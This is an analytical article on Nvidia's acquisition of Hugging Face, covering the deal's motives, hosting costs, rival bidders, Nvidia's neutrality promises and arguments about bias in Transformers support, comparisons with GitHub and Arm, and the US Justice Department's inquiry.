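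The incident may have affected Hugging Face more than Nvidia. Delangue has blamed it on engineering mistakes at his own company, according to Artificial Studio. Hugging Face had to protect millions of repositories with a few hundred employees, and Huang listed safety and reliability among the things Nvidia could improve. So better security is plausibly part of what Delangue meant by "resources", though he doesn't seem to have said so directly.

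### Was hosting too expensive?

A rough calculation suggests that the rising cost of storing enormous files for free did not by itself force Hugging Face to find a richer owner. Its new storage system held 77 petabytes (77 million gigabytes) in October 2025. At two cents per gigabyte a month, close to what big cloud companies charge, that would cost about $18 million a year, or 12% of annual revenue of $150 million. A customer of this size would probably pay less.

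The estimate leaves out the cost of sending files to millions of users and running free applications, which could exceed the cost of storage. Storage has also grown since then. But the company was nearing profitability, so future hosting costs are a more convincing worry than current ones. Serving 100 million users instead of 18 million could cost several times as much, and most of the new users would pay nothing.

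### Were there other bidders?

The evidence for competition between buyers is stronger. Business Insider had reported takeover interest before The Information named a price, and SiliconANGLE cites reports that Salesforce wanted to buy the company. According to Huxiu, Huang said he had wanted Hugging Face to stay independent, but that others were trying to buy it.

Huang had a reason to describe the purchase this way, because it makes Nvidia look like a protector of the platform and helps justify the price. The other bids are not public, so outsiders can't tell how serious they were. Still, his statement fits the earlier reports, and Nvidia had a clear reason to buy Hugging Face if another company might. A rival chip maker or a cloud company with its own chips could have made Hugging Face's software work best on its own hardware. Salesforce doesn't sell AI chips, but it could have used the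 platform to support its own business software.

Competition also helps to reconcile Huang's account with Delangue's. Delangue could have gone to Huang voluntarily, but because somebody else had made an offer. Companies that receive an unwelcome bid often look for a buyer they prefer. Nobody has published the dates of Salesforce's approach and Delangue's first call to Huang, so it is unclear which came first. If Salesforce did, Delangue may have been choosing a buyer rather than deciding whether to sell. If he called Huang first, the other bids may have done little more than raise the price.

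## Can the platform stay neutral under Nvidia's ownership?

Nvidia will probably let competitors keep publishing on the Hub, because shutting them out would ruin what it is paying for. Equal treatment inside the Transformers library is less certain. If new models arrive a little later or run a little slower on AMD and Intel chips, outsiders will struggle to prove bias, and Nvidia's promises don't clearly forbid it.

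Hugging Face grew partly because none of the big companies that used it owned it. Google, Meta and OpenAI publish competing models there, and Amazon and Microsoft offer its models to their cloud customers. Chip makers that compete with Nvidia invested in 2023 and wanted the company's software to run well on their hardware. For that, they sometimes have to discuss a chip with Hugging Face before it goes on sale, which is awkward if Nvidia owns the company. A user called NitrAI wrote in *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face* that the site's whole appeal had been "a neutral location" for testing models on any chip.

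Nvidia's competitors have not left the platform so far. In December 2026 Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, published *Ergo*, a model with 598 billion weights, on the Hub. But Nvidia doesn't own the platform yet, so this is weak evidence of what Amazon will do once it does.

### What Nvidia has promised

Huang made several promises in his announcement, and Nvidia repeated some of them in its 8-K. Inside the Suits, a site that tracks executives' promises, counts three promises in the filing.

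| Subject | Wording in Huang's post | Among the three in the filing? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" | Yes |
| Models | Support for open models "from every model builder" | Yes, as users' freedom to upload and download what they choose |
| Other chips | "multi-accelerator development and deployment" | Yes |
| Clouds | The same for "multi-cloud" work | No |
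| Nvidia hardware | "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face" | No |

An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, that speeds up AI calculations. Inside the Suits attributes the last promise to Huang's personal account on X, but the same sentence is in his post on Nvidia's blog. This matters because Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia can't dismiss a statement on its own blog as his personal opinion.

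The promises are broad, but Nvidia could keep its hardware optional and still make it the easiest choice. Huang didn't promise that other chips would get new models on the same day as Nvidia's, or that Hugging Face would rank Nvidia's models in search the same way as everyone else's. He also didn't say whether AMD and other chip makers would get the same detailed download records as Nvidia.

Delangue went further than Huang. In Artificial Studio's paraphrase, he said Nvidia had committed to keeping the platform open, independent and "compute agnostic", meaning it wouldn't favour any type of chip. But Huang didn't promise independence in his post, and Hugging Face's whole team is due to join Nvidia.

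### Who could enforce the promises?

Developers probably can't hold Nvidia to its promise of neutrality. Huang's blog post isn't a contract with them, and it names no outside monitor, penalty or minimum period. The filing carries more weight, because American law punishes companies that mislead investors. But shareholders who sued would normally have to show that they had lost money, and a platform that steered customers towards Nvidia chips might well make them richer.

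For now the promises depend mostly on Nvidia's intentions, which became harder to judge when Huang left. Delangue called it a sad day and promised to fight harder than ever for open-source AI, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia would expand the platform and make AI more open, and nobody asked her about the purchase in the question session.

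Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report* on open models, is less confident. In *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), he argues that Nvidia still has a financial interest in open models, but he considers them one of Huang's personal bets and expects the generous funding to end. If he is right, neglect may be a greater risk to the platform than favouritism.

### Hartford's argument

Eric Hartford, the creator of the Dolphin model, explained to Forlini why he expects a bias even if Nvidia's managers mean what they say. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

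1. Most people can't easily use a new type of model until Transformers supports it.
2. Hugging Face's engineers decide which code to accept and what to fix first.
3. They already lean towards Nvidia, because most users have its chips. Hartford considers this natural.
4. After the sale, they will work for a company that profits when customers choose those chips.
5. Their decisions will therefore favour Nvidia more than its popularity justifies, even if nobody orders them to.

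Hartford blames "the dynamics of ownership" and rules out a conspiracy. Suppose an engineer has a free week to fix either a bug that slows a model on Nvidia chips or one that slows it on AMD's. If both affect the same number of users, she could reasonably start with either. If she starts with Nvidia's every time, each choice is defensible, but AMD's users wait longer all year. The retention awards add a motive that Hartford didn't mention, because employees who receive Nvidia shares will personally gain when Nvidia does well.

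A recent bug suggests how long such problems can last. *Transformers Model Integration Contracts* (Ziadé, 2026) describes a change on 30 July that was meant to make the T5 model use a faster calculation. The change also exposed the words that a related model, UMT5, was supposed to predict during training. Nothing crashed, and the bug stayed in the main version of the code for almost two months. It had nothing to do with Nvidia, but if an honest mistake can go unnoticed for that long, so can a slow decline in support for a less popular chip.

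Even temporary delays could affect what customers buy. Imagine that an Nvidia chip rents for $4 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, while a competitor's rents for $3 and produces 900:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

The Nvidia chip costs $1.11 per million tokens, and the competitor's costs $0.93. If a new model runs at half speed on the competitor's chip until somebody adapts the code, its cost there doubles to $1.85. A customer who compares the two during those weeks will buy from Nvidia, and may not check again for years.

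There is no public evidence that this has begun. Ziadé reports that Hugging Face runs more than 200,000 GPU tests of Transformers a day and lists AMD and Intel chips among its test hardware. Outsiders can watch whether those tests continue after the sale and how quickly engineers fix failures.

### Could others take over the code?

Anyone may fork Transformers and develop the copy separately. Hundreds of people have contributed to the library, according to The AI Brief's *The PR you would have opened yourself*, so people outside Hugging Face know the code. AMD, Intel and Amazon have the money and the motive to fund an alternative.

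Copying the Transformers code takes minutes, but maintaining a fork is expensive. The library supports over 750 types of model, and laboratories keep adding more. A new team would need engineers who understand the code, and Nvidia is paying many of the best ones to stay. Laboratories would also have to submit each new model to two libraries, or choose one. Competitors would probably take on this work if Nvidia removed support for their chips. They are less likely to do so if support arrives three weeks late, so the threat of a fork does more to deter Nvidia from removing support than from delaying it.

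They don't have to replace the whole library, though. Amazon's page for Ergo explains how to run the model with either Transformers or vLLM, and chip makers can improve vLLM's support for their hardware themselves. This weakens Hartford's claim that Transformers is the gatekeeper, at least for customers who only want to run a finished model.

### Could users leave the Hub?

A fork of Transformers wouldn't replace the Hub, which also needs storage, accounts and an audience. A competitor could start by copying the most popular public models, where their licences allow it. Downloads are concentrated in these models, so a fairly small collection would meet much of the demand. Users can already make Hugging Face's software download from another site by changing one setting, and many people in China do.

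Private models and models with access conditions would be harder to move, because only their owners can decide to move them. Publishers also have little reason to leave first, because their audience would stay behind. They might all remain on Nvidia's site even if they would all prefer a neutral one.

### Would favouritism hurt Nvidia?

Nvidia is paying so much largely because the platform is so widely used. If Nvidia drove away AMD, Google and the Chinese laboratories, it would own a less useful website and slow the spread of open models. This is a strong reason to expect the Hub to remain open.

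It is a weaker reason to expect equal treatment. Nvidia's chip sales are so much larger than Hugging Face's revenue that a slight bias could be profitable even if some customers left. Hartford's argument is most convincing for small biases like this, where all three replies to him are weakest.

### Nvidia as publisher and host

Nvidia will also compete with companies whose models it hosts. Huang calls Nvidia "the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face". He presumably means the number of models and datasets it has published, since Alibaba's Qwen models have far more downloads.

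Forlini points out that, as owner, Nvidia could advertise its own models on the site. Many visitors choose from lists of popular or trending models, so a small change in how the site ranks them could shift many downloads from one model to another. Kress has already boasted that Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, is the most widely used American one on OpenRouter. The conflict of interest may grow, since Nvidia is in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, another developer of open models, according to Stan.

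### What happened to GitHub

AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) describes Microsoft's $7.5 billion purchase of GitHub in 2018 as the closest comparison, though not an equivalent one. GitHub had about 28 million users, so Microsoft paid roughly $268 per user, compared with the $718 per user Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face.

When Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub, many open-source programmers distrusted the company, which had spent years fighting the free operating system Linux. Some moved their projects to GitLab, a competitor. Microsoft promised that GitHub would operate independently and that programmers could keep using any language, tool or cloud. The European Commission approved the purchase without conditions, reasoning that Microsoft wouldn't make GitHub less open because programmers could switch and the site would lose value. Nvidia's defenders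 now make the same argument about Hugging Face.

The Commission was largely right about openness. People still use GitHub to write software for Amazon's and Google's clouds, private repositories became free for small teams in 2019, and the site passed 100 million users in 2023. GitHub kept less of its independence. In August 2025 its chief executive announced his departure, and Microsoft moved the company into its AI division instead of appointing a successor.

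GitHub's most controversial change after Microsoft bought it in 2018 was Copilot, an AI programming assistant trained on public code. Few people had expected such a product at the time of the sale. GitHub launched it in 2021, and a group of programmers sued the following year over the use of their work. Nvidia could similarly find a use for Hugging Face's data that nobody thought to restrict before the sale.

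Nvidia also has more power over Hugging Face's users than Microsoft had over GitHub's. In 2018 Microsoft was behind Amazon in cloud computing, and most programs on GitHub could run on any ordinary computer. Large AI models need specialised chips, and Nvidia dominates that market. GitHub mostly stored other people's code, whereas Hugging Face also writes Transformers, the library that gets models running on each type of chip. GitHub's history is good evidence that the Hub will stay open, but much weaker evidence about Transformers.

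Artificial Studio compares the purchase to a less encouraging case, Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which licensed chip designs to hundreds of competing companies. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to pay $40 billion, but Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm complained, the US Federal Trade Commission sued, and the deal collapsed in 2022. Arm's customers had built their products around its designs and would have needed years to replace them. Most users could leave Hugging Face much faster, so the case against this purchase is weaker.

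### The Justice Department's inquiry

On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US Justice Department was asking about the purchase. According to Stan's summary, officials want to know whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution ..." and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt competitors. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the questions.

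Officials ask such questions about many large purchases, and they have not accused Nvidia of anything in this one. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports no public sign of a formal challenge or a "second request" as of 29 October. A second request requires the companies to hand over many more documents, and they can't complete the deal until they comply and a further waiting period ends. The department normally keeps merger reviews confidential, so the lack of news isn't very reassuring for Nvidia.

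The Justice Department was already investigating Nvidia's business practices. The inquiry began under President Biden and became public in August 2024, when Associated Press' *The government is reportedly investigating Nvidia for anticompetitive practices* (2024) relayed a report about competitors' complaints. A month later, Reuters' *Nvidia gets subpoena from US DoJ, Bloomberg News reports* (2024) described officials' concern that Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena.

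The older investigation has expanded to include several deals. Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (2026) reports that officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They are also examining its 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules jobs on supercomputers. AI specialists worried about access to that software too, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. Its treatment of SchedMD's users may be the best available guide to what Hugging Face's users can expect.

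The two inquiries could have different results. An investigation of Nvidia's general conduct can last for years, but Nvidia cannot complete this purchase without regulatory approval. The department could sue to block the sale or negotiate conditions, such as equal technical support for other chips or limits on who at Nvidia can see customers' data. A court could enforce those conditions, unlike the commitments in Huang's blog post.

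France is separately investigating Nvidia on antitrust grounds, according to Stan. The European Commission generally reviews a purchase automatically only when at least two of the companies involved have large sales in the EU, and Hugging Face's revenue is probably too small for that. National authorities can sometimes refer smaller deals to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia was buying Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share GPUs, and the Commission approved that purchase without conditions.
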